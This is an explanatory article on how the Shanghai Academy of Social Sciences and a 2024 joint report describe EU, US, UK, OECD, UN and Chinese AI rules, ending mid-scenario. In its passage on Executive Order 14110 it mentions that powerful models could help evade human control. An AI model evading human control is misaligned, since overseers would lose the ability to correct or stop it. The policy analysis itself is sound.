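# The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences on global AI rules and international AI governance

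## The academy and how its writing on AI reaches the public

The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences (SASS) is a government-funded research institution and think tank in Shanghai, founded in 1958. It covers fields from literature and religion to economics, law and international relations. Some of its scholars write about how the European Union, the United States and international bodies regulate artificial intelligence, how the United States and China compete over it, and what China proposes for the rest of the world. The academy's name is easily confused with those of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a larger, national body in Beijing, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a separate foreign-policy think tank in Shanghai.

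Some of the academy's institutes are older than the academy itself, according to two affectionate anniversary essays by Wang Lingyi, a former academic secretary to one of its presidents. The history institute began in 1956 under the Chinese Academy of Sciences and joined SASS two years later (Wang, 2026, *风骨年华、抚今追昔*). The economics institute also began under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, on the instructions of Premier Zhou Enlai (Wang, 2026, *老大楼、寻呼机、传奇英雄*). The best public figures on the academy's size are old. China Daily's *Graduate School of Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences* (2018) reported 760 staff, half of them with doctorates, and some 650 graduate students.

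### The Party, the city and the money

The academy's Communist Party secretary is Quan Heng, who according to Wang's essay is also a deputy head of the propaganda department of the Party's Shanghai committee. Its president is Gan Chunhui, though some English-language reference pages still list an earlier president, Zhang Daogen. *上海社会科学院出版社三大专业出版中心在沪揭牌* (2026), a People's Daily Online news item about the academy's publishing house, also lists Gan as deputy secretary of the academy's Party committee, which places him below Quan in that committee. These posts make it unlikely that the academy would knowingly promote an article at odds with Party policy, though they don't prove that anyone dictates what a particular scholar writes.

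City leaders have been open about what they expect of the academy. At its 60th anniversary ceremony in 2018, a deputy head of the same propaganda department (officially the "publicity department" in English) read out a letter from Li Qiang, then the Party's secretary in Shanghai. Li wrote that the academy "must always uphold the guidance of Xi Jinping Thought" (Zhou, 2018, *SASS marks 60th anniversary with ceremony*).

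Most of the academy's money comes from the government. Its accounts for 2025 show an income of 614.7 million yuan, 78 per cent of it from the government appropriation. Nearly all the rest, 132.5 million yuan, was earned income, mostly from research projects. The accounts don't break down that income by client, and some clients may be public bodies, so the public share could be higher. The academy's departmental budget for 2026, *上海市2026年市级部门预算*, projects an income of 734.5 million yuan, including 493.9 million from city finances. That would reduce the appropriation to about 67 per cent of income, but only if earned income grows by more than 40 per cent in a year and "other income" rises from under one million yuan to more than 50 million.

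According to the same budget, the academy aims to become a first-class "new socialist think tank" that Shanghai's Party committee and government trust and cannot do without. Its list of duties puts research on the theory of socialism with Chinese characteristics first and policy research second, and also includes explaining and publicising social-science theory.

The main research programme, which has 15.6 million yuan of public money, also has targets of at least 100 papers in the academy's top grade and at least 40 internal briefings that draw written comments from leaders of provincial or ministerial rank or above. A second programme, with 12 million yuan, has targets of 150 papers in core journals, 25 books, 25 articles in mainstream media and 50 such briefings.

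The public does not normally see the briefings, so an outsider who reads the academy's newspaper articles and reports is reading only part of its output. This is probably not the part the academy values most, since it measures itself by officials' comments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from published texts whether academy scholars are franker about Brussels or Washington in briefings than in print.

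The academy has also come up in an American espionage case. In 2017 US prosecutors charged Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, with passing defence secrets to Chinese agents, one of whom had set up a phone call on the pretext of a job with SASS. The FBI alleged in court papers that the Shanghai branch of China's Ministry of State Security frequently uses the academy as cover for its operatives and academy employees as "spotters and assessors". This allegation by a rival government's investigators concerns intelligence work and has no bearing on whether an academy scholar has described the EU's AI law correctly.

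### Who at the academy writes about AI

The academy consists of a headquarters and 15 institutes. None of the 15 is devoted to AI, so the subject is scattered.

Some of the academy's writing on AI comes from its Institute of Applied Economics, which puts advice to policymakers ahead of academic economics. The first project in the institute's 2026 plan is a study of the international competitiveness of the AI industry. The departmental budget allots a total of 480,000 yuan to that study and nine others, which is very little, though salaries are budgeted separately. Xu Limei, the lead author of an August 2026 newspaper article on AI, is an associate researcher at the institute.

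Ji Haiqing heads the section on the philosophy of science and technology at the academy's Institute of Philosophy. *人工智能与人类命运* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site The Paper that the academy reposted, covers a public conversation between Ji and Wang Zhan, who chairs the city's federation of social-science associations. They talked mostly about work, human fulfilment and Shanghai's industrial strategy. A few lines near the end cover global governance, but the reporter paraphrases "the two experts" jointly, so they offer little evidence of what Ji in particular thinks.

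The Institute of Information Science is the most likely place to find sustained work on foreign digital regulation. Its own profile, which a Chinese magazine site carried in 2020, lists an annual "blue book" on cybersecurity since 2015, another on the global digital economy since 2017, and a master's degree in cyberspace governance. The law institute publishes a journal, *Political Science and Law* (《政治与法律》), and the institute for international affairs publishes one on international relations. Elsewhere, AI is more a research tool than a subject of study. One project at the economics institute uses explainable AI (models whose reasoning people can inspect) to study how financial trouble spreads between institutions.

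Little of the academy's writing about foreign governments' AI rules is easy to find. Two texts on AI governance stand out, a joint report from 2024 and the article by Xu and a co-author, but neither analyzes a foreign statute closely. The academy plans to publish many journal papers each year, so its scholars may well have written more about European or American law.

### Whose view is it?

It is wrong to attribute most of this writing to SASS itself. How far a text represents the academy depends on who signed it and how it was published.

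The joint report *Research Report on Global AI Governance* came out in November 2024 through the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation that holds an annual summit in the town of Wuzhen. Fifteen Chinese institutions "jointly launched" it, with SASS listed first. The others include Fudan University, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the People's Public Security University of China, which trains police. According to the preface, "experts from" eleven named institutions and from "other think tanks and universities" did the research. Neither the cover nor the preface names any individuals, so it is unclear which passages SASS wrote.

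SASS is named first on the joint report, so it presumably accepts the contents as an institution, whereas a signed article may reflect only its author's views. But fifteen bodies this different would have trouble agreeing on anything adventurous, so their joint statements are better evidence of what mainstream Chinese policy research could agree on in late 2024 than of any view peculiar to SASS.

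Xu and Li (2026), in *坚持创新与治理并重 加快建设全球人工智能创新高地*, argue that Shanghai should pursue AI innovation and AI governance together. The article appeared on 4 August 2026 on page 9 of *Liberation Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Shanghai committee. It opens with a decision the committee had just adopted on making the city a centre for AI development and governance. Xu is from the academy, while Li Xianli teaches business administration at the Shanghai Lixin University of Accounting and Finance.

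That night the academy reposted the article on its account at Shangguan News, *Liberation Daily*'s online platform. The headline of the repost credits "Xu Limei and others". At the foot are three notes:

- The source is *Liberation Daily*.
- The propaganda department of the academy's Party committee, which doubles as an office for disseminating research, carried out the "production review".
- The text represents only the views of the account holder, and Shangguan News merely provides the platform.

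The second note shows that the propaganda department, a Party office inside the academy, looked at the repost and was content to circulate it under the academy's name. This amounts to permission and some promotion, but falls well short of an official position. The note covers only the repost, so it leaves open who approved the article before the newspaper printed it. The review is also routine. The same line appears under the account of Ji's book-fair conversation and under The Paper's *纪念抗战胜利81周年，上海社科院成立抗日战争史研究中心* (2026), a report on a seminar about the war against Japan. The department is one of the standing offices in the 2026 budget for the academy's headquarters, *上海市2026年市级单位预算*.

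Read literally, the third note makes the article the view of the account holder, which is the academy. But the platform attaches identical wording to the report on the wartime seminar, which included a paper on road maintenance in Hubei, and nobody would take that report as the academy's official position. The wording protects the platform from complaints, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about what the academy endorses. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies provides a more useful disclaimer. The copyright page of Lu, Tian and colleagues (2023), *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the views as "the author's own" and not necessarily those of the institution. The repost of Xu and Li's article has no equivalent, but it is sensible to attribute the argument to them rather than to the academy.

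Journal papers are the furthest from an institutional statement. Their authors sign them, give an affiliation and answer for the argument. The academy pays for these papers and counts them towards its targets, but this does not mean it adopts their conclusions. The papers are still subject to supervision. In the departmental budget, the law institute's goals for *Political Science and Law* include publishing on time, satisfying readers and ensuring that the content complies with the rules. A signed paper is therefore good evidence of what its author is willing to argue in print, within limits that the author knows. If it criticises a foreign law in detail, readers can check the criticism against the law, whoever paid for the paper.

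### The rules and proposals under discussion

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sets stricter duties for riskier systems. In *《欧盟人工智能法案》的背景、主要内容与评价*, an overview for a Chinese law journal, the German law professor Däubler explains that the Act bans some uses outright as unacceptable and imposes requirements on providers of "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data governance and extensive record-keeping. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Däubler worries that the Act may overburden small firms and that its vague provisions will be hard to apply.

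President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in October 2023. It directed federal agencies to draw up standards and guidance, and it required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, two months after the joint report came out, so the report's description of American policy was soon out of date.

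The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that does not include China, adopted the non-binding OECD AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. They commit governments to promoting AI that respects human rights and is transparent, robust and accountable.

The United Nations deals with AI through several overlapping processes rather than a single instrument. An advisory board that the Secretary-General set up in 2023 delivered its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024. That year the General Assembly also passed two resolutions on AI, and the Global Digital Compact provided for an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments on AI governance.

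China's main statement is the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that the government issued in October 2023 on developing AI, keeping it secure and governing it internationally. The Paper's *为智能时代立心，为文明进步开路* (2026), a celebratory commentary, links that initiative to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which was established in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding member states.

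## How the 2024 joint report describes foreign and international AI rules

The joint report that the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and 14 other institutions issued in November 2024 has 18 short pages plus a list of documents. About a page and a half covers individual countries, including China. The names and dates are mostly right, but the report explains almost nothing about what foreign laws require. A reader who relied on it would not learn that the EU and the United States had set very different limits on AI.

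### Scope and survey

Fudan University, Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Zhejiang Normal University and the Fuxi Institution appear on the cover but not in the preface's list of institutions that did the research. Their experts may be among the unnamed others the preface mentions, or the four may only have lent their names.

The 2024 joint report defines "global AI governance" as a collaborative process in which international organisations, governments, technology companies, NGOs and others jointly write and carry out principles, norms, standards, policies, laws and institutions, with the aim of keeping the world secure and the use of AI peaceful. The definition is broad about who takes part and what counts as a rule, but "jointly" doesn't fit all the rules the report covers. The EU wrote its AI Act by itself, and an American president can issue an executive order without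 consent from abroad. Including such rules is sensible because they also affect foreign companies, but the report doesn't explain how one government's law becomes global governance.

The 2024 joint report leaves out military AI because it "falls into a separate international regulatory process". This is a common choice, and the EU AI Act also excludes military AI. But the omission means the report does not cover the uses of AI on which governments are least likely to cooperate.

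The survey has four parts. The part on multilateral bodies covers the UN and its agencies, the G20, the BRICS group and the OECD. The part on "multi-party mechanisms" covers mostly bodies that governments don't run: the engineers' association IEEE, the standards organisation ISO, the World Economic Forum, the mobile operators' association GSMA, and the World Internet Conference, which published the report. The part on countries covers China, the United States, the EU, the UK, Kenya, Egypt and Kazakhstan. The last part describes large technology companies as "the main players in formulating and implementing global AI rules" but doesn't name any.

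The 2024 joint report has six sentences on China, two each on the EU and the UK, and one long one on the United States. It concludes from these summaries that countries broadly agree on general principles but that the mechanisms remain "highly fragmented". That may well be true, but the report gives no example of two rules that differ, and its summaries are too short for a reader to find one.

### The appendix

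The appendix to the joint report lists 31 documents from 22 "major actors", dated between 2019 and 2024. Seven come from the UN system. Ten come from individual governments or regional blocs: three from China, two from the United States, and one each from the EU, the UK, Japan, Singapore and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The other 14 come from groups such as the G7, from summits and conferences, and from industry and standards bodies.

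The reading list is decent, and in places it goes beyond the main text. It is the only part of the 2024 joint report that mentions the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, or anything from Japan or Singapore.

The appendix omits the AI policies of Kenya, Egypt and Kazakhstan, which the main text describes, and lists nothing from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East, even though the report says developing countries have too weak a voice. It also omits the Global Digital Compact, which the main text treats as a milestone, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed. Without those commitments, the list has no documents from the companies that build AI. The appendix gives one line each to a binding EU regulation and a mobile-industry roadmap, without indicating that only the regulation can lead to a fine.

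### The European Union

The 2024 joint report describes the EU as concentrating on legislation. It calls the AI Act "the first ever act of this kind" and says it was launched "to lead global AI governance".

The joint report is right to credit the EU with being first. Su and Shen (2024), two legal scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also call the EU AI Act the world's first dedicated law on AI governance in *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生"布鲁塞尔效应"吗？*. They list its aims as safety, innovation, respect for fundamental rights and protection of the EU's internal market. The EU also wants to lead on AI rules, and they examine whether its rules will spread abroad. The joint report mentions only this ambition and leaves out what the law contains.

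The report leaves out the basic design of the EU AI Act, its tiers of risk. The tiers remain in the official text, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page presents as amended in July 2026, and a company's duties depend on where its product falls. If it sells software for sorting job applications, the system is high-risk and brings a long list of duties. If it runs a customer-service chatbot, its main duty is usually to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. A spam filter brings hardly any duties. The omission is strange because the report later recommends a "risk-based governance philosophy", and the Act is the best-known example of one.

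The EU AI Act's timetable has changed a good deal since the 2024 joint report. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review explains that it moves the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education and credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts other high-risk deadlines in 2028. Software for sorting job applications is therefore not yet subject to most of the duties the EU designed for it.

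In other respects the law has become stricter. The amendment prohibits AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These prohibitions are due to apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendment also gives the AI Office, the Commission's specialist unit, a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

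### The United States

The 2024 joint report describes American policy in one sentence, which begins with an "emphasis placed on innovative development". It cites Executive Order 14110 as an example and lists three purposes: more money and talent for innovation, best practices and standards for managing risk, and export controls on advanced chips to keep the United States in the lead.

This is a lopsided account of the order. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), sets out eight principles. The first is that AI "must be safe and secure", and the second concerns innovation. The others cover workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad, which Biden defined as including safeguards as well as technology. The chip controls came from separate Commerce Department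 rules, though a reader of the joint report could easily think they were part of the order.

The more serious omission is the compulsory reporting that Biden directed the Commerce Department to impose on developers of potential "dual-use foundation models". These are large, broadly trained models that could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon, automate serious cyberattacks or evade human control. Developers had to report the results of safety tests and how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

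Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Those customers would have included Chinese firms that rented American computing power, so the fifteen Chinese institutions would likely have noticed the proposal.

In fairness to the drafters, a single sentence could not have covered the whole order, and most of it does consist of instructions to federal agencies. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying mainly to government in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

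The description fits later American policy better. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. A December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by claiming that leadership in AI will promote American "dominance across many domains". Trump had won the election shortly before the joint report came out, but the report doesn't mention him, so the description probably wasn't a forecast.

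Safety testing has since returned in a different form. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine certain advanced models before other trusted partners receive them. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service points out that it will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government's approach hasn't been wholly voluntary. The Service sees a shift from AI safety under Biden to AI security, especially against cyberattacks.

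### One model under two rules

The two summaries leave out a lot, as a simple example shows. Suppose a company trained a general-purpose model in 2024 using 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk. This model's training compute is three times the threshold. Its provider should notify the AI Office within two weeks, according to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The provider can contest the presumption by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no such risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. If that fails, the provider must evaluate the model, reduce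 the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Section 4.2 of Biden's order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until the Commerce Department set its own definition. The same model took 30 per cent of that number, so the company would not have had to report it.

The American rule could still have required the company to report in two cases. If the training data had been mainly biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold would have dropped to 10²³, and the model would have been 300 times over it. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second and very fast connections between machines. At full speed, such a cluster would finish this training run in about three and a half days. A company that owned one would have had to report the cluster but not the model. On a cluster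 a tenth as fast, the run would take 35 days, and the company would not have had to report either the cluster or the model.

The tenfold gap between the main European and American thresholds was a real policy difference. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which was above the European threshold but below the American one. Crossing the European threshold also brought continuing duties, while crossing the American one mainly brought reporting requirements. The joint report describes Europe only as legislating and America only as supporting innovation, so a reader might guess that America had no threshold.

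Today that guess would be roughly right. The European threshold was still 10²⁵ operations in the July 2026 text, though the European Commission's *Recital 111* describes it as an initial figure that should change with technology. The American threshold ended with Biden's order. Under Executive Order 14409, officials decide which models to cover by testing their cyber capabilities against classified benchmarks rather than by counting operations.

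### The UK, the OECD and the UN

The 2024 joint report describes British policy as "supportive of innovation", which is accurate. In the 2023 white paper listed in the report's appendix, the British government chose not to propose a new AI law straight away and asked existing regulators to apply five principles, such as fairness and accountability, in their own fields. Britain has since put off AI legislation and published a plan for AI "opportunities", according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

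The joint report also credits Britain with the first global summit on AI safety, in 2023, and with the resulting Bletchley Declaration. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons (2024) notes in *人工智能的法律探究* that twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the declaration. China was one of them, and it is a little surprising that the joint report doesn't mention this. Its English text calls the event the "Global AI Security Summit", but the actual name was the AI Safety Summit. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so "security" in the joint report can mean anything from preventing accidents to protecting the state.

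The 2024 joint report mentions the OECD in only one sentence, as an example of organisations that "have also updated relevant recommendations". The OECD's 2019 recommendation contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five pieces of advice to governments, on matters such as research funding and training. The 2024 revision put more weight on safety, including people's ability to override or shut down a system that risks causing harm.

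One sentence on the OECD's AI principles is too little, because other governments have borrowed so much from them. Executive Order 14110 defines AI as machines that predict, recommend or decide in pursuit of goals that people have set, which is almost identical to the OECD's 2019 wording. The EU AI Act's definition closely follows a later OECD version. The G20 took its AI principles from the OECD's in 2019, and China accepted them as a G20 member. The appendix lists the G20 and OECD documents next to each other but doesn't mention the connection.

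The 2024 joint report treats the UN much more generously, saying that it "has played a major leading role". It cites the Secretary-General's advisory body, two General Assembly resolutions, the Global Digital Compact and the work of UN agencies. These facts are accurate, but none of the instruments is binding. The advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), states that its members served in a personal capacity and that no member is expected to endorse every point. The joint report complains about exclusive blocs but omits the useful fact that the United States drafted one of the two resolutions and China the other.

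The UN therefore leads in the sense that it is the only place where nearly every government can take part, which matters a lot to countries outside the OECD and the G7. But it has not written the rules that companies have to follow. The Council of Europe's convention, which binds the countries that ratify it, has one line in the report's appendix.

*Global AI Governance* (2026), from People's Daily Overseas Edition, reports that the UN has since set up the scientific panel and the dialogue that the Global Digital Compact provided for. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue brings governments and others together to talk, so neither can issue binding rules. The drafters call for a further UN body.

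### Two claims about China

The joint report calls China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI "the world's first legislation on generative AI". King & Wood Mallesons calls them only China's first dedicated legislation on the subject. They came into force on 15 August 2023, about a year before the EU AI Act. The report's claim may be right if "legislation" includes rules from government departments, since the Cyberspace Administration and six other departments issued the measures and China's legislature did not pass them as a statute. However, China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, already covered software that generates text, images and sound. A safer description is that the Interim Measures were among the first binding national rules written specifically for generative AI, which doesn't conflict with the EU's claim to the first general AI law.

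The other claim gets the number of a UN session wrong. The report states that China released an action plan on AI capacity-building "during the 19th United Nations General Assembly". The 19th session opened in 1964, and China released the plan in September 2024, during the 79th. A *Xinmin Evening News* page from July 2024 helps confirm the numbering, since it reports that the 78th session adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building on 1 July that year. The web version of the joint report has the same error, which does not affect the substance but suggests that nobody checked the English text very closely.

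### Closer studies from elsewhere in Shanghai

There is no known signed study of the EU AI Act or the American orders by an academy scholar, though one may exist in a Chinese journal. The joint report's summaries therefore cannot yet be compared with an individual SASS author's argument.

Other Shanghai institutions have gone into more detail, and their work could easily be mistaken for the academy's. In the summer of 2026 the city's planning office for philosophy and social sciences issued several studies for Chinese companies that do business abroad. East China University of Political Science and Law (2026), in *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告*, examines which Chinese products fall into each of the EU AI Act's risk tiers and what developers, importers and distributors have to do. Shanghai International Studies University (2026), in *欧盟人工智能监管体制研究报告*, argues that the EU is trying to secure its "digital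 sovereignty" and to spread its values abroad through technical standards. Shanghai University of International Business and Economics (2026), in *美国人工智能管控政策与企业出海风险*, describes American policy in 2026 as moving from restriction to relaxation and back to tightening.

The difference in detail probably has a lot to do with the readers. An exporter needs to know whether its product counts as high-risk and when the duties begin, while a sentence on each country is enough for an international conference audience.

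Su and Shen come closest to a real argument about the EU law's influence. They accept that the EU has exported its rules on data and the environment, but think competition between regulators may stop it from doing so with AI, because governments want rules that suit their own industries. They advise China to stay close to the emerging global consensus and to combine general AI legislation with laws for particular uses. The World Internet Conference's *Global Legislative Development in AI Governance Experience and Prospects* (2026) returns to the subject and compares American, European and Chinese legislation on data security, algorithmic bias and liability. The 2024 report does not attempt this kind of comparison.

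## How the academy's writing presents China's proposals

The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and its 14 partners took most of the recommendations in their 2024 joint report from the Chinese government. The closest match is the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), which Xi Jinping announced at a Belt and Road summit that October. China's ambassador sent it to the UN Secretary-General within days (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The joint report repeats whole phrases from the Initiative but changes a few things.

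### The two texts compared

| Point | Initiative, 2023 | Joint report, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Suppliers of AI should respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. Nobody should use AI to manipulate opinion, spread disinformation or interfere abroad. | Repeats the duty on suppliers and the ban on interference. Adds each country's right to choose its own governance plan. Leaves manipulation and disinformation out of the principle. |
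| Development and security | Equal emphasis on both, testing by level of risk, and AI always under human control. | Repeats the balance and the risk-based approach. Adds safety measures at every stage from research to use. Omits the demand for human control. |
| Equal rights | Every country may develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. Technology should be open-source. | Repeats equal "rights, opportunities, and rules". Adds open markets and action against monopolies. Omits open source. |
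| Developing countries | More representation, and help to close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it. | Repeats both. Adds computing power, algorithms and public AI literacy. |
| Exclusive groups | Opposes ideological lines, exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures". | Repeats the first two. Complains of "technological blockades" instead of coercive measures. |
| UN body | Supports "discussions" at the UN about an institution to govern AI. | Calls for work towards establishing one. |

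The change on the UN body matters most. In 2023 the government supported only talks about creating one, which committed it to very little. A year later the fifteen institutions wanted the body to be created. They copied its tasks almost word for word from the government's text, so they were going further in a direction the government had already chosen. They gave no details of its members, voting rules, budget or powers.

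The complaint about exclusive groups has a second official source. The drafters oppose organisations that "maliciously obstruct technological development in other countries". Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, quote nearly the same phrase from official Chinese statements and cite a foreign ministry paper from 2022. They also note that China has a practical interest here, because American chip controls exposed its dependence on foreign technology.

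The drafters' reason for dropping the demand for human control is less clear. They want AI to be more controllable, but they mention ethics rules to stop it from "losing control" only in a list of issues that people are discussing. Perhaps they thought this was enough. Xi was still calling for human control when he spoke in Shanghai in July 2026, according to The Paper's commentary on his speech. The drafters also left out the government's appeal for restraint with military AI, because they had decided not to cover military uses.

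Most of the drafters' own additions are practical. They propose that countries assess AI risks together, using compatible methods worked out under the UN, and that major powers set up emergency contacts. They also want a global platform for sharing data. They give a "crucial" role to the World Internet Conference, their own publisher, alongside the International Organization for Standardization and the World Economic Forum.

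### Balancing development and security

The joint report calls for encouraging innovation and applying safety measures throughout, but it doesn't explain when a safety concern should delay a release. Almost anyone can agree to balance development and security, so the principle is useful only if it helps a regulator decide what to do with a product that is both promising and risky.

Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe Chinese policy as very optimistic between 2015 and 2018 and more cautious from 2019. They call the overall approach "prudent but accommodative", with economic development as the clear priority. That priority fits badly with the Initiative's "equal emphasis".

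Ding Botao (2022), then an associate research fellow at the academy's information institute, had earlier worked out the balance in more detail, though only for Shanghai. In *人工智能“上海高地”如何筑就*, written for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily nine months before ChatGPT's release, he recommended bold trials and cautious expansion. Officials would approve low-risk products quickly, and public bodies and state-owned companies would buy them first to set an example. Companies would test riskier products in particular districts and expand only once the products had matured.

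Ding also wanted insurance to cover accidents regardless of who was at fault. If a self-driving car hit someone, the insurer would pay whether the driver, the carmaker, the software developer or the online platform had made the mistake. A guarantee fund, an idea he borrowed from European robotics policy, would top up the payments. He proposed that government, companies, researchers and the public discuss major uses of AI together, since companies care about profit, the public about safety and the government about fairness.

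This is a more useful account of balance than the joint report's, because a city official could act on it, but it still favours industry. Ding warned against delaying innovation for the sake of absolute safety, and he didn't explain how officials should decide which products are high-risk. The article is about building an industry in one city, so it is weak evidence of his views on international rules.

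### The argument for the UN

The central argument of the joint report has four steps:

1. Countries agree on general principles for AI, but their rules and institutions are fragmented.
2. Developed countries lead the older and more influential forums.
3. Most developing countries lack leading AI companies, and they have too little capacity and too weak a voice.
4. The UN should therefore be the main channel for AI governance, and building capacity in developing countries should be a core task.

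AI rules are fragmented, as the gap between the European and American training thresholds showed. But the drafters also defend each country's right to choose its own governance plan, which will lead to different rules when countries use it. Opposing fragmentation is compatible with defending this right if governments share some things, such as test methods, and decide the rest for themselves. The drafters hint at this when they ask for "globally interoperable" risk assessment, but they don't specify which decisions should stay national.

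The claim about developed countries is clearly true of the OECD and the G7, but less true of the G20, the BRICS group and the UN, which the report also surveys. Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist writing in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* (2025), argues that Beijing has quietly built coalitions of developing countries that vote with it in UN bodies. If she is right, developing countries already have some influence there, and China has a good deal. A defender of the Chinese position could reply that this is a reason to do more through the UN, since a country doesn't need AI companies to vote there.

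Chen Baihui, who heads a digital-economy institute in Singapore, makes a similar case in Xinhua's *专家：中国推动人工智能全球治理迈向体系化新阶段* (2026). He argues that a few countries or companies cannot write rules that represent the world, and that Southeast Asian countries want to help write those rules as well as use AI. Xinhua, a state news agency, was unlikely to publish an attack on Chinese policy, but the argument is still a good one.

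The drafters' argument is weaker when they describe linking AI with "freedom, democracy, human rights" as a habit of developed countries, because they also want AI governance to respect human rights and conform to "universal values" that include democracy and freedom. The disagreement must therefore be over what these words require and who gets to judge.

The claim that developing countries lack capacity is the best supported of the four, though the joint report gives no figures to support it. According to World Bank data in The Paper's commentary, high-income countries have 77 per cent of the world's capacity in colocation data centres, which rent space to many customers, and low-income countries have less than 0.1 per cent. That leaves nearly 23 per cent for middle-income countries, a group that has long included China, so "developing countries" covers places with very different needs.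 The data are an imperfect measure of AI capacity because they exclude data centres that technology companies build for themselves.

Chen argues that a country without skilled regulators cannot manage the risks of AI, so helping it build capacity makes everyone safer. Critics worry about what comes with the help. Thibaut notes that Huawei sells governments all-in-one AI systems, often with financial incentives and training that promotes Chinese approaches to regulation. She makes a similar complaint about Washington, which she thinks wants other countries to depend on American technology. A fair test for either supplier is whether the buyer can inspect the system, switch to another one and write its own rules. The joint report recommends supplying computing power and algorithms without any such conditions.

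The help China is offering is also modest so far. In July 2026 Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, along with regional cooperation centres and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. If 130 developing countries shared the training places equally, each would get about eight a year.

Even if the first three steps are right, the conclusion about the UN only partly follows. The UN's wide membership helps with representation, but building capacity takes money, chips and trained people, and ending fragmentation takes rules that governments will accept as binding. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, points out that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty on AI, but he believes AI needs global regulation and that the UN should have provided it.

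### Sovereignty and its critics

"Sovereignty" can mean that a foreign company must obey the law of the country where it sells its AI. Hardly anyone objects to this, and the EU AI Act also requires it of foreign companies. It can also mean that outsiders have no right to object to how a government uses AI on its own people. Critics of China's position have this second meaning in mind.

Konstantinos Komaitis, also writing for the Atlantic Council, argues that China promotes state control under the name of sovereignty and uses UN processes to spread that model. His colleague Iria Puyosa adds that digital-rights groups in Africa and Latin America often criticise their own governments for adopting Chinese-influenced data rules, because government control of citizens' data makes surveillance and repression easier. Both were writing about a Chinese action plan from July 2025, but their objection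 applies equally to the principle in the joint report.

There is a serious case for a principle of sovereignty, because a small country that buys its AI from abroad has little bargaining power, and the principle gives it grounds to refuse a product or insist on its own terms. Puyosa accepts that Chinese proposals on data may suit what African and BRICS countries want. The joint report also gives companies, research institutions, social organisations and individuals a part in governance, so it does not propose leaving every decision to governments.

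The text of China's proposals doesn't make clear which meaning China intends. China asks countries to respect human rights and follow international law, but it also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. If a government used facial recognition to track peaceful critics and a foreign company refused to supply it, the company could appeal to human rights, and the government could call the refusal interference.

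### When a model causes harm abroad

Suppose country A lets companies publish powerful models without safety tests. A company there puts a model online for anyone to download, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers in country B.

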